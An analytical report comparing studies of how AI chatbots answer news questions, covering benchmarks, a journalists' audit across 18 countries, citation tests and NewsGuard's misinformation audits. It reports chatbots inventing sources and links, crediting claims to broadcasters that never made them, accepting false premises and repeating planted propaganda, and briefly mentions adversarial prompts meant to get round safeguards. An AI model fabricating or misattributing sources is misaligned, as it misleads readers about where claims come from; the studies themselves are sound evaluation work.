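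Even when the chatbots had no answer options to choose from, each question tested only one detail. Journalists' audits find far more faults because they judge whole answers, and a single false claim is enough to make an answer faulty. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which reports the company's own test of longer news answers, found at least one false claim in 25% of Gemini's answers, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's.

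### Where the errors came from

The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers over the 14 days. Three language models sorted them into eight types, and the majority decided.

| Type of error | Number | Share | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | Found nothing relevant enough |
| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | Answered from a page on the right topic that gave different details |
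| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | Found the right information but submitted its answer wrongly |
| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | Put its own reasoning or memory above the page it had found |
| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 49 | 3.3% | Misread the right page |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | Confused dates or gave outdated information |
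| Qualifier binding | 23 | 1.5% | Dropped a qualifier, for example "proposed" before a new law |

All three models chose the same type for just over half of the errors. In 141 cases each chose a different type, and a fixed order of priority decided which one was used. The shares are therefore approximate, but the first two types are so much larger than the rest that they would probably remain the largest under any reasonable sorting.

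Source divergence is the least familiar of these types. One question, put in Hindi on 9 February, was what percentage of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%. GPT-5 answered about 10% and linked to what *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a Stanford HAI summary by two of the researchers, describes as an English-language industry portal. English sources commonly give 10% to 12%.

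GPT-5's answer accurately reported the page it found and linked to. It is harder to tell whether the answer was true, because the two figures count different things at different times. The question also didn't mention the BBC article, so someone who wanted to know how many sailors are Indian may have got a good answer. The test counted it as wrong because it didn't match the article. Part of the 32.7% therefore reflects answers that differed from one chosen article but weren't necessarily false.

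Source divergence also happens within one language. A model may report crude oil imports when the article gave total imports, or count only the men in a cricket competition. It may also give general knowledge about a subject when the question asked what a particular speaker said.

An earlier news report can cause the same problem. BBC Arabic reported that the Moroccan authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from Ksar el-Kebir because of floods. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, probably from earlier in the floods. Since 50,000 was not among the answer options, it chose 10,000, which contradicted its sources.

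Some errors began with conflicting sources. For example, the BBC put American tariff revenue for the previous year at $240 billion. Gemini 3 Pro found figures of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion, and chose the last. One of its sources for that number gave an annualised rate, and another combined customs and excise duties. Because the figures differed partly in what they measured, a good open-ended answer would have explained what each one covered, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for such an explanation.

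An answer marked wrong is sometimes at least as good as the one in the answer key. When a question asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, the key used the BBC's figure of "about six million". Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the averages for each season and answered five million. The researchers acknowledge a number of such cases. They corrected four plainly faulty answer keys but left the debatable ones unchanged when scoring.

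Inference override at least includes the memory conflict of the earlier experiments, now in a live setting. It made only about 1% of all answers wrong, so chatbots seldom rejected a correct page once they had found it. Sometimes the model replaced the article's figure with a standard one. For example, one article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles (about 4,023 km), but the usual figure is 4,096 km. Inference override made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of every other model's. But Gemini 3 Pro made few errors overall, and 21.2% of them is about 28 answers out of 2,100. GPT-5 made more than twice as many errors, so it may have overridden as many pages.

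Answer formatting errors matter less to ordinary users. When asked which Indian government department houses the country's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 once submitted option A, then explained that the answer was the Cabinet Secretariat, option D. A reader would have been puzzled but seen the right answer.

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is retrieval rather than reasoning, because models that found the right page almost always read it correctly. This correctly identifies the stage at which most errors arose, but not whether the model or the search engine needs fixing. The model writes the search query and chooses which results to use, so a badly worded query counts as a retrieval failure even if the search engine worked perfectly. The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' search systems, and they acknowledge that their categories don't separate the model's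 errors from the search engine's.

### The Hindi gap

Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% on the questions from five of the BBC services, and 79.3% on the Hindi questions. Every model did worst in Hindi, where accuracy ranged from 54.6% for GPT-4o mini to 90.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Excluding GPT-4o mini, an older model, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Stanford HAI reports that the error rate without that model was about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere.

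The models wrote fluent Hindi, so the researchers looked for the cause in the search. They suggest that when the search system can't find the Hindi article, it returns an English page on the same topic and the model answers from that, as in the question about sailors. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site, including every Hindi news outlet. Models from different companies also tended to make the same wrong substitutions.

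The citation figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. English Wikipedia received only 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions, against 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the most cited of the leading outlets that publish mainly in Hindi. Chatbots also relied heavily on English Wikipedia for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, yet were about as accurate in those languages as in English, within about two points. They made nearly twice as many errors in Hindi as in French, but source divergence made up almost the same share of errors in both languages (38.5% in Hindi and 39.5% in French). Source divergence was therefore nearly twice as common in Hindi, but so were the other errors taken together. The use of English pages in place of Hindi ones probably explains part of the gap, and a general difficulty in finding Hindi pages may explain much of the rest.

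At least two other factors could have widened the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more stories about local affairs, transport and education, and the chatbots did worse on those topics in every language. When the researchers compared questions on the same topics, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. All the searches also came from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so a person in Delhi might have received more Hindi pages. The researchers didn't repeat the test from India, so it's unknown how large the gap would be for users there.

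### The same questions without search

When the researchers switched off web search for the US & Canada questions, accuracy dropped from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, by 46 points, and GPT-5's fell the least, by 31 points.

The same comparison supports the view that search causes much of the Hindi gap. Without search, GPT-5 scored about 58% on the English questions and about 60% on the Hindi ones, so the Hindi questions were no harder for it to answer from memory. With search, it scored about 89% in English but only 75% in Hindi, a gain about half as large.

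It may seem odd that a model could answer more than half of these questions from memory, since the events happened after its knowledge cutoff. Luck is part of the explanation. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among five options on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/5.

An accuracy of 57%, roughly the average without search, gives k = 46%. The true share is probably lower, because a model that can rule out one or two options guesses right more often than chance. Many stories also concern people and disputes that were in the news long before the cutoff, so a model can often work out a likely answer.

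LiveNewsBench, from Zhang and colleagues, has no answer options, and scores without search are much lower. Gemini 3 Pro answered 20.5% of the questions correctly from memory and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 13.0%. One question was about which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock. Several models correctly named the CIA, apparently because of its history of covert operations abroad. A user can't tell from such an answer that the chatbot guessed without searching.

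### Questions with a false premise

The questions in the main test were all well formed. People often get a name or a date wrong when they ask about the news, so Suzgun and colleagues also altered one detail in each of 100 US & Canada questions and put them to four of the models.

One altered question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson. GPT-5 replied that Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. and cited pages that supported this. The name was right, but the reply did not correct the false claim that he had died.

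Each altered question had a sixth option, either "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer". The table gives percentages. The last column shows how often the model pointed out or corrected the false detail in its reasoning, whichever option it then chose.

| Model | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false-premise questions | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96 | 70 | 59 |
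| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 19 | 36 |

Answering correctly depended on more than noticing the false premise, as the last two columns show. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78 false premises but answered only 46 questions correctly, so in at least 32 cases it noticed the error and still chose a wrong option. Grok 4 answered 70 questions correctly but noticed only 59 false premises, so at least 11 of its correct answers came without any sign that it had noticed the error.

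The researchers' explanation is that noticing a false premise and finding the right answer are partly separate abilities. They think Grok 4's search often returned the correct facts even when the model hadn't noticed the false premise, whereas Claude noticed it but then failed to find the right alternative or chose the wrong one.

The scoring is another possible explanation. Although the paper describes recovering the true facts as one way to succeed, a chart caption defines a correct answer as one in which the model abstains, which here means choosing the sixth option. A chatbot might have replied that the user must mean the elder Jackson and chosen his birth name, Jesse Louis Burns, from the list. That answer would have corrected the user and supplied the missing fact, but it would have been marked wrong. Some of Claude's 32 cases may be of this kind. Grok 4 could have chosen "Insufficient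 information to answer" only because its search found nothing that matched the question.

If the sixth option was always correct, a program that chose it every time would have scored 100%. The ordinary questions didn't offer this option, so the test can't show how often each model would have chosen it when the premise was true. GPT-5's 19% may therefore reflect both a failure to notice errors and a preference for definite answers, in line with the tendency to guess on short factual questions. The 36% in the last column is a poor result that doesn't depend on the options.

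A model that accepts a false premise may also put it into its search query, and the results will then tend to fit the mistake. For example, it might search for news of Prime Minister Adler in country X when Adler is not the prime minister.

The test doesn't show how often chatbots mislead people in practice. The researchers, who call their results suggestive, used only English questions from four days and had a language model write plausible false details. Mistakes in real users' questions may be easier to spot than these. Fact-checkers have often already written about false premises taken from propaganda, such as the one in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), so chatbots may handle those differently.

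### Questions that need several searches

A BBC question can be answered from a single article. Zhang and colleagues designed LiveNewsBench, released in February 2026, so that a typical question would need several articles. Their software collects an average of about five articles on each event from a list of about 100 news outlets. The researcher who checked the questions rejected about 15% of them.

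The researchers varied how many searches a model could make before answering. When search was allowed, the model could also open up to five pages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | No search | 1 search | 3 searches | 5 searches | 7 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 48.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 53.5 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 67.0 |
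| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 29.5 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 22.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 | 7.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |

Most of the improvement came between one search and three, but GPT-5.2 answered 62.5% of the questions correctly after a single search, so one was enough for many of them. Scores with one search were also low because some models ignored the limit or formatted their requests wrongly, and the software counted those tasks as failed. This is why Kimi K2 Thinking did worse with one search than with none.

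Allowing more searches didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell 15 points when the limit rose from five searches to seven, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell almost ten when it rose from three to five. With 200 questions, a drop as large as Claude's is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The search software could matter more than the number of searches. These scores come from the researchers' own software, which gave every model the same search engine. GPT-5.2 rose from 74% to 90% when it used OpenAI's search service instead, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's. The researchers couldn't control how many searches the companies' services made, and they can only speculate about why the scores changed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7% on the BBC questions with Google's search, but 60.5% here with five searches on a different engine. The questions here were also harder and had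 no answer options, so the search engine isn't the only difference, but a score on either test depends on both the model and its search system.

All the models in both tests are now at least one generation old. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace their questions every three months, which should keep the benchmark useful for newer models. They exclude questions whose answers may change, and are working on a separate test for those. That test would cover cases like the evacuation of Ksar el-Kebir, where a chatbot has to recognise that a figure was right when a journalist reported it but is now out of date.

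## Journalists' audit of news answers in 18 countries

Chatbots usually answer questions about the news in several paragraphs, with links, quotations and some interpretation. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected more than 3,000 such answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, in 14 languages, and their own journalists marked them. The BBC led the project, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. They published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

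The broadcasters chose 30 core questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They favoured subjects that most of them had covered, and did not consider how hard a question was. Staff put each question to the free version of each chatbot in a new chat. They added a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible" to see how the chatbots treated their reporting. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test.

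In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to questions that some broadcasters had added about local and national affairs. The journalists didn't know which chatbot had written each answer, and they judged each answer by the facts on the day it was written.

### What counted as a significant issue

| Criterion | What the journalist checked | Answers with a significant issue |
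|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Do the sources given support the claims? | 31% |
| Accuracy | Are the facts right, and do direct quotes match their source? | 20% |
| Context | Does a non-expert get enough information to understand the answer? | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Is it clear which is which? | 6% |
| Editorialisation | Does the answer add a judgement that seems to come from the broadcaster? | 6% of answers that used its content |

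For each criterion, journalists could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or choose "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. An answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing issue. Project teams checked every significant issue before including it in the results.

The audit's headline figure, 45%, is the share of answers with a significant issue on at least one criterion. The share rises to 81% when lesser issues are counted.

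An answer could fail on context even if its numbers were real. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, scientists had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's answer therefore implied a share of 11%, when the share among the events studied was 86%.

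The rate of significant issues also varied with the type of question. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

### A dead pope and an absent broadcaster

In late May 2025, the broadcasters asked who the pope was. Francis had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. When Finland's Yle asked in Swedish, ChatGPT answered that Francis was the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church. One of its links led to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which was irrelevant to the question.

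Answering the broadcaster NOS in Dutch, Copilot named Francis as the current pope, then added that he had died on 21 April 2025, citing Wikipedia's article about him. The date of death probably came from that page, and the claim that Francis was still pope may have come from the model's memory. If so, this was a memory conflict in which the model repeated both claims without resolving the contradiction.

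In the second example, Canada's CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini replied that climate change had made the fires much more likely and severe. The answer contained no obvious factual error, but it repeatedly credited this view to CBC News. Its five links led to NPR, PBS, Britannica and two other sites, not to CBC. The Canadian journalists could find such statements only in CBC's interviews with experts.

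Gemini presented the experts' conclusion about climate change as the broadcaster's own position, and a reader who followed the links couldn't have discovered this. The claim itself may well be right, so the answer might have passed a test that compared it with an answer key.

### Why Gemini did so badly

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the difference came from sourcing, with significant issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and no more than 24% of any other chatbot's. By the published counts, though, Gemini did slightly better than the others on factual accuracy, excluding quotations. It made significant factual errors in about 14% of its answers, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT.

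In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify, often with a phrase such as "according to" and a broadcaster's name. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of answers. The questions asked for a broadcaster's sources, which may have added to the problem. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles.

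A later Canadian test gives some support to this explanation. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four companies' models about 140 Canadian news articles with web search on. When not asked for sources, Gemini named a Canadian source in only 2% of its answers. The researchers used the companies' programming interfaces and had AI tools help code the answers, so their results are only loosely comparable with the broadcasters'. Still, ordinary users who don't ask for a particular broadcaster's sources would probably see fewer false credits of this kind. Asking for those sources doesn't so easily explain why 42% of Gemini's answers in the broadcasters' audit had no link to a specific page.

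### Nearly half wrong, or one in six?

The broadcasters' audit found faults in 45% of answers, while the six chatbots tested by Suzgun and colleagues answered 88% of same-day news questions correctly. Much of this gap arises because the two tests count different things as faults. Even within the audit, the error rate varies widely with the measure, as the table shows. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published results.

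| What counts as a fault | Share of the core answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue on any criterion | 81% |
| Any factual inaccuracy, including minor ones* | 48% |
| A significant issue on any criterion | 45% |
| The same, leaving out Gemini* | 34% |
| A significant factual error or misquotation | 20% |
| A significant factual error, leaving out quotations* | 17% |

The last figure is the closest to what a multiple-choice test measures, and it isn't far from that test's error rate of 12%. It still covers a whole answer, however, not a single detail. If an answer contains n claims and each has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, then

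P(at least one false claim) = 1 − pⁿ.

If errors were independent, a chatbot that gets 98% of its claims right would make at least one mistake in 18% of answers with ten claims and 33% of answers with twenty. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share of faulty answers would be lower.

The audit also gave the chatbots no answer options. The broadcasters tested free apps from mid-2025, including ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, while most of the models in the multiple-choice test were newer.

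The broadcasters had a stake in the result. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the audit, says that the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the chatbots' names protected against favouring one company over another, but the journalists knew that a machine had written every answer and that many answers drew on their employer's work. The test included no answers written by people, so it can't show how often a journalist's summary would fail the same criteria.

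The journalists' strictness may also have affected the figures. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of ratings. Each set covered only about 120 answers, but chance alone would rarely produce such a wide range. Some of the variation may reflect how well the chatbots handle different languages, and the EBU and BBC accept that some probably reflects differences in judgement. But many of the errors, such as those about who was pope in May 2025, can be checked without relying on a journalist's opinion.

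### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a similar test with answers from December 2024. In its own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% over about six months. Significant problems in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and problems with context from 22% to 13%.

These figures come from 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The 14-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the smaller fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. For ChatGPT this isn't surprising, because both rounds used GPT-4o.

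The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate how much the products had improved. But coordinating 22 organisations meant choosing the questions further in advance, so the second round had fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly. This may make the improvement look larger than it was.

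The EBU planned to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the October 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so it probably had no newer results by then. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model in the free version of ChatGPT before the audit came out, so the audit is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

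### Links that don't lead to the news

A wrong link is a problem even when the statement it accompanies is true, because readers use the link to check the statement. Journalists in the audit reported that checking one answer could take several hours, partly because the sources were so hard to trace. Yle's team used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

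The Tow Center tested citation separately from the rest of the answer in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). Researchers copied an extract from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave the extracts to eight AI search tools and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. They used only extracts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

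The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Several tools made up links, and some cited a copy on another site instead of the original article. A copy may give readers the same information, but the original publisher loses the credit and the visit. Even publishers that had licensed their articles to an AI company couldn't count on accurate citations.

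The test doesn't measure everyday performance, because few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot to find out where it came from. The eight tools tested are also old now. But the extracts were exact and an ordinary search could find the articles, so the tools' errors can't be blamed on misquoted text or articles missing from search results.

Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at the University of Quebec in Montreal, ran a test closer to everyday use. Every morning in September 2025, he asked seven chatbots in French for the five most important news stories in Quebec, with a short summary of each and the exact URL of at least one article about it. He describes the results in *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, which J-Source republished from The Conversation.

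Roy recorded 839 responses. Seven chatbots over 30 days could give only 210 complete replies, so the 839 must be individual stories. Futurism, which describes them as links rather than responses, gives the counts for most of the categories below. The last count is calculated by subtraction.

| What the chatbot gave as its source | Stories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A link to an actual article | 311 | 37% |
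| An incomplete link, such as a news site's home page | 239 | 28% |
| A link that didn't work | 140 | 17% |
| No real news outlet | 149 | 18% |

The last group included government sites, lobby groups and invented sources. Gemini attributed a story about a school bus drivers' strike to a news outlet called fake-example.ca, which doesn't exist. School transport had been disrupted that day, but the cause was a technical problem with the buses.

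Of the 311 stories with a working link, 142 had a summary that matched the article. Roy reports that 47% of summaries were accurate, which fits if he also counted four that the chatbot had plagiarised. So 17% of the 839 stories had both a working link and an accurate summary in the chatbot's own words. Many of the other stories had no usable link against which Roy could check the summary, so they were not necessarily false.

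Roy rated just over 45% of the summaries he could check as partially reliable, usually because the chatbot had added a conclusion. For example, ChatGPT wrote that an accident north of Quebec City had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas". The article mentioned no such debate, and Roy knew of none. He found similar additions in 111 stories. If all of these were among the partially reliable summaries and had no other fault, ignoring the additions would raise the accuracy rate to about 83%.

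Some errors were much worse than an unsupported closing sentence. Grok wrote that asylum seekers sent to the northern town of Chibougamau had been mistreated and that most had quickly left. The newspaper article it used described the trip as a success, with job offers for 19 of the 22 people. Roy was the only judge and asked about one province in one language, so his examples are a better guide to other news than his percentages.

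In their test of Canadian articles, Bridgman and Owen found that 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the researchers asked for sources, the share of answers that named one rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude. The companies could therefore make their chatbots name sources more often by default, though the audit of Gemini suggests that a named source also needs a link to the right article.

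### When an AI model marks the answers

Human marking is slow, which limits how often anyone can repeat such an audit. Forum AI, a company founded in 2025, used AI judges instead in a study it released in May 2026. The study put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and graded 12,542 answers. About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate, at 9%, and the other three ranged from 25% to 43%.

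Its most alarming figure is that 90% of answers about elections were flawed, meaning they had a factual error, a political slant or an unsuitable source, such as a foreign state-controlled outlet. Only about 36% contained a factual error, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In the broadcasters' audit, too, the combined figure was much higher than the rate of factual errors.

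Good sources didn't guarantee accurate answers. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained a false claim. One answer credited two quotes to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, when NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

Forum AI describes the answers as "expert-judged", but experts didn't read all 12,542. Former officials, economists, journalists and other specialists helped define what a good answer looks like, and the company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. That leaves 14% disagreement, which is large compared with some of the error rates. If the judges were equally likely to miss a real error and to report a false one, then

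reported error rate = 0.86 × true rate + 0.14 × (1 − true rate).

A reported rate of 30% would then mean a true rate of about 22%. But this formula can't give a reported rate below 14%, and ChatGPT's was 9%, so the judges' mistakes can't follow this pattern. The 86% may also combine judgements of accuracy, neutrality and source quality. To correct the figures, a reader would need to know how often the judges missed factual errors and how often they reported errors that weren't there.

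Random mistakes by the judges are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 9% for ChatGPT and 43% for Grok. A consistent bias could explain more of it, for example if one chatbot's style made the judges more likely to mark its answers as false. Like the chatbots they mark, AI judges can also rely on outdated training data or find the wrong page, and might then mark a correct answer about recent news as false. Human experts could test for this by marking a random sample of each chatbot's answers without seeing the AI grades. Anthropic, whose chatbot did badly on accuracy, told Bloomberg it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

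## False stories planted on the web

Some of the web pages that chatbots find were made to spread false stories. Two tests of how chatbots handle such stories seem to disagree. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers about the news in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. In July 2026, NewsGuard worked on another test with NPR, the American public broadcaster. This time the chatbots debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia in about three quarters of their answers, and NPR wrote in its headline that they had done "surprisingly well".

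### Ten false claims per audit

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes how the company audits chatbots. Analysts choose ten claims from its catalogue of proven falsehoods and give every chatbot three prompts about each: a neutral question, a prompt that treats the claim as true, and a prompt written as if by someone who wants to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards. An audit of ten chatbots therefore produces 300 answers.

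An answer that refutes the claim counts as a debunk. One that neither refutes nor repeats it, such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment", counts as a non-response. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation, even if it adds a warning. The table gives percentages of all answers, and an asterisk marks figures calculated by subtraction.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked |
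|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51* |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65* |

The July figures come from IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor* and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of "more than 28%" for 11 chatbots. NewsGuard released the next audit, for May 2026, on 8 June, but its public page gives no rate.

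The reported doubling depends on the choice of month. The rate of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, but it fell from 30% to 20% between July 2024 and July 2025. The 15-point rise from July to August 2025 probably happened too quickly for the chatbots to have become so much worse. A change in the claims tested is a more likely cause, because each month NewsGuard tests claims that are spreading at the time.

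Three hundred answers sound like a large sample, but answers about the same claim tend to go wrong together. In August 2025, for example, six of the ten chatbots repeated a fabricated story that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, according to The Decoder. If N is the number of answers, m the number of answers per claim and ρ the correlation between answers about one claim, then

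effective number of answers = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If there are 30 answers per claim and answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented value), 300 answers give about as much information as 44 independent ones. The margin of error around a rate of 35% is about 14 percentage points either way, instead of 5. The audits are therefore good evidence that leading chatbots often repeat recent falsehoods, but weak evidence of a trend.

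NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It bases the audits on two databases it owns, and its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* advertises the company as a leading provider of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). That service is easier to sell when chatbots fail the audits. Outside checking is therefore more important, although the commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and NewsGuard supplies its prompts only on request.

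### What happened to the refusals

The fall in non-responses is much better supported than the rise in false answers, since it appears in both pairs of months. NewsGuard attributes the fall to web search. Chatbots that once replied that their training data was too old, or that the subject was too sensitive, now look for web pages and answer from them. NewsGuard sees this as a trade-off, because some of those pages are false.

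Between the two Augusts, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, debunks rose by 14 and false answers rose by 17. Whether the chatbots got worse overall depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a kind of marking that gives one point for a right answer, zero for no answer and a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 1, the chatbots' average score barely changes, from 0.33 in 2024 to 0.30 in 2025. With a penalty of 3, it falls from −0.03 to −0.40. For a question about an election rumour, many people would choose the higher penalty.

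Non-responses and false answers both fell between the two Julys, so there was no trade-off between them in that period. The arrival of search also can't explain Perplexity's record, because Perplexity was already a search product in 2024, when it debunked every claim in the August audit. A year later, it repeated false claims in 47% of its answers. More false pages on the web, harder claims or changes to the product could each explain the increase.

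Refusing to answer also had drawbacks. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and fewer refusals made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts. NewsGuard, quoted by The Decoder, concedes that refusing "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark".

### Chatbots against search engines

For the test with NPR, NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and its fact-checks of them. Researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard's staff put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access. NPR entered them into four search engines and collected the AI summaries that three of the engines (Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo) display above their links.

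NPR checked whether each AI-generated answer began with an accurate reply or challenged the premise, whether it analysed the claim accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It rated an answer a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete failure if it met none, and muddled otherwise. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

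The chatbots left the falsehoods unchallenged less often than the search results did. An unfairly strict test of the search engines is unlikely to explain this difference, because search results passed if they included one sound link among several false ones, even though a reader might have clicked on a false one.

The AI summaries failed more often than ordinary search results, though they debunked the falsehoods in most cases. Google's summaries usually debunked them, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on very few answers. The summaries can also be hard to check. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found the linked sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries.

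Google disputed the method. Its spokesperson told NPR that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The second point is right, so the results don't measure how often ordinary answers mislead people. It weakens the comparison between chatbots and search engines much less, because both received the same questions.

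Google's point about useful context is harder to judge. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the story to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had published no such report; the story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, which some readers would not have reached.

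### How far apart the results are

The results of the two tests differ less than their headlines do. The chatbots debunked about 75% of the falsehoods in NPR's test and 75% in NewsGuard's July 2025 audit. In January 2026 they debunked at most 72%. Much of the contrast arises because NewsGuard compared the chatbots with a perfect record and with their own past results, while NPR compared them with the search engines people would otherwise have used.

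However, similar totals don't prove the tests measured the same thing, because their methods differ in ways that could change the score a lot.

The most important difference is probably in the wording of the prompts, because NPR left out the hostile ones, which imitate a propagandist. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 20% of its answers to neutral and leading prompts and in 60% of its answers to hostile ones (both figures are invented). It will score 33% in a test with all three kinds and 20% without the hostile ones. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the hostile prompts on the ground that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test for misuse, but the combined figure is a poor measure of the risk to an ordinary user.

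In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested whether the wording of a question affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-attributed sources. He collected 300 answers from four chatbots to questions about the war in Ukraine, asked in five languages. These sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to requests for material supporting a fixed opinion. These percentages aren't rates of false answers, because a chatbot can cite such a source in order to refute it.

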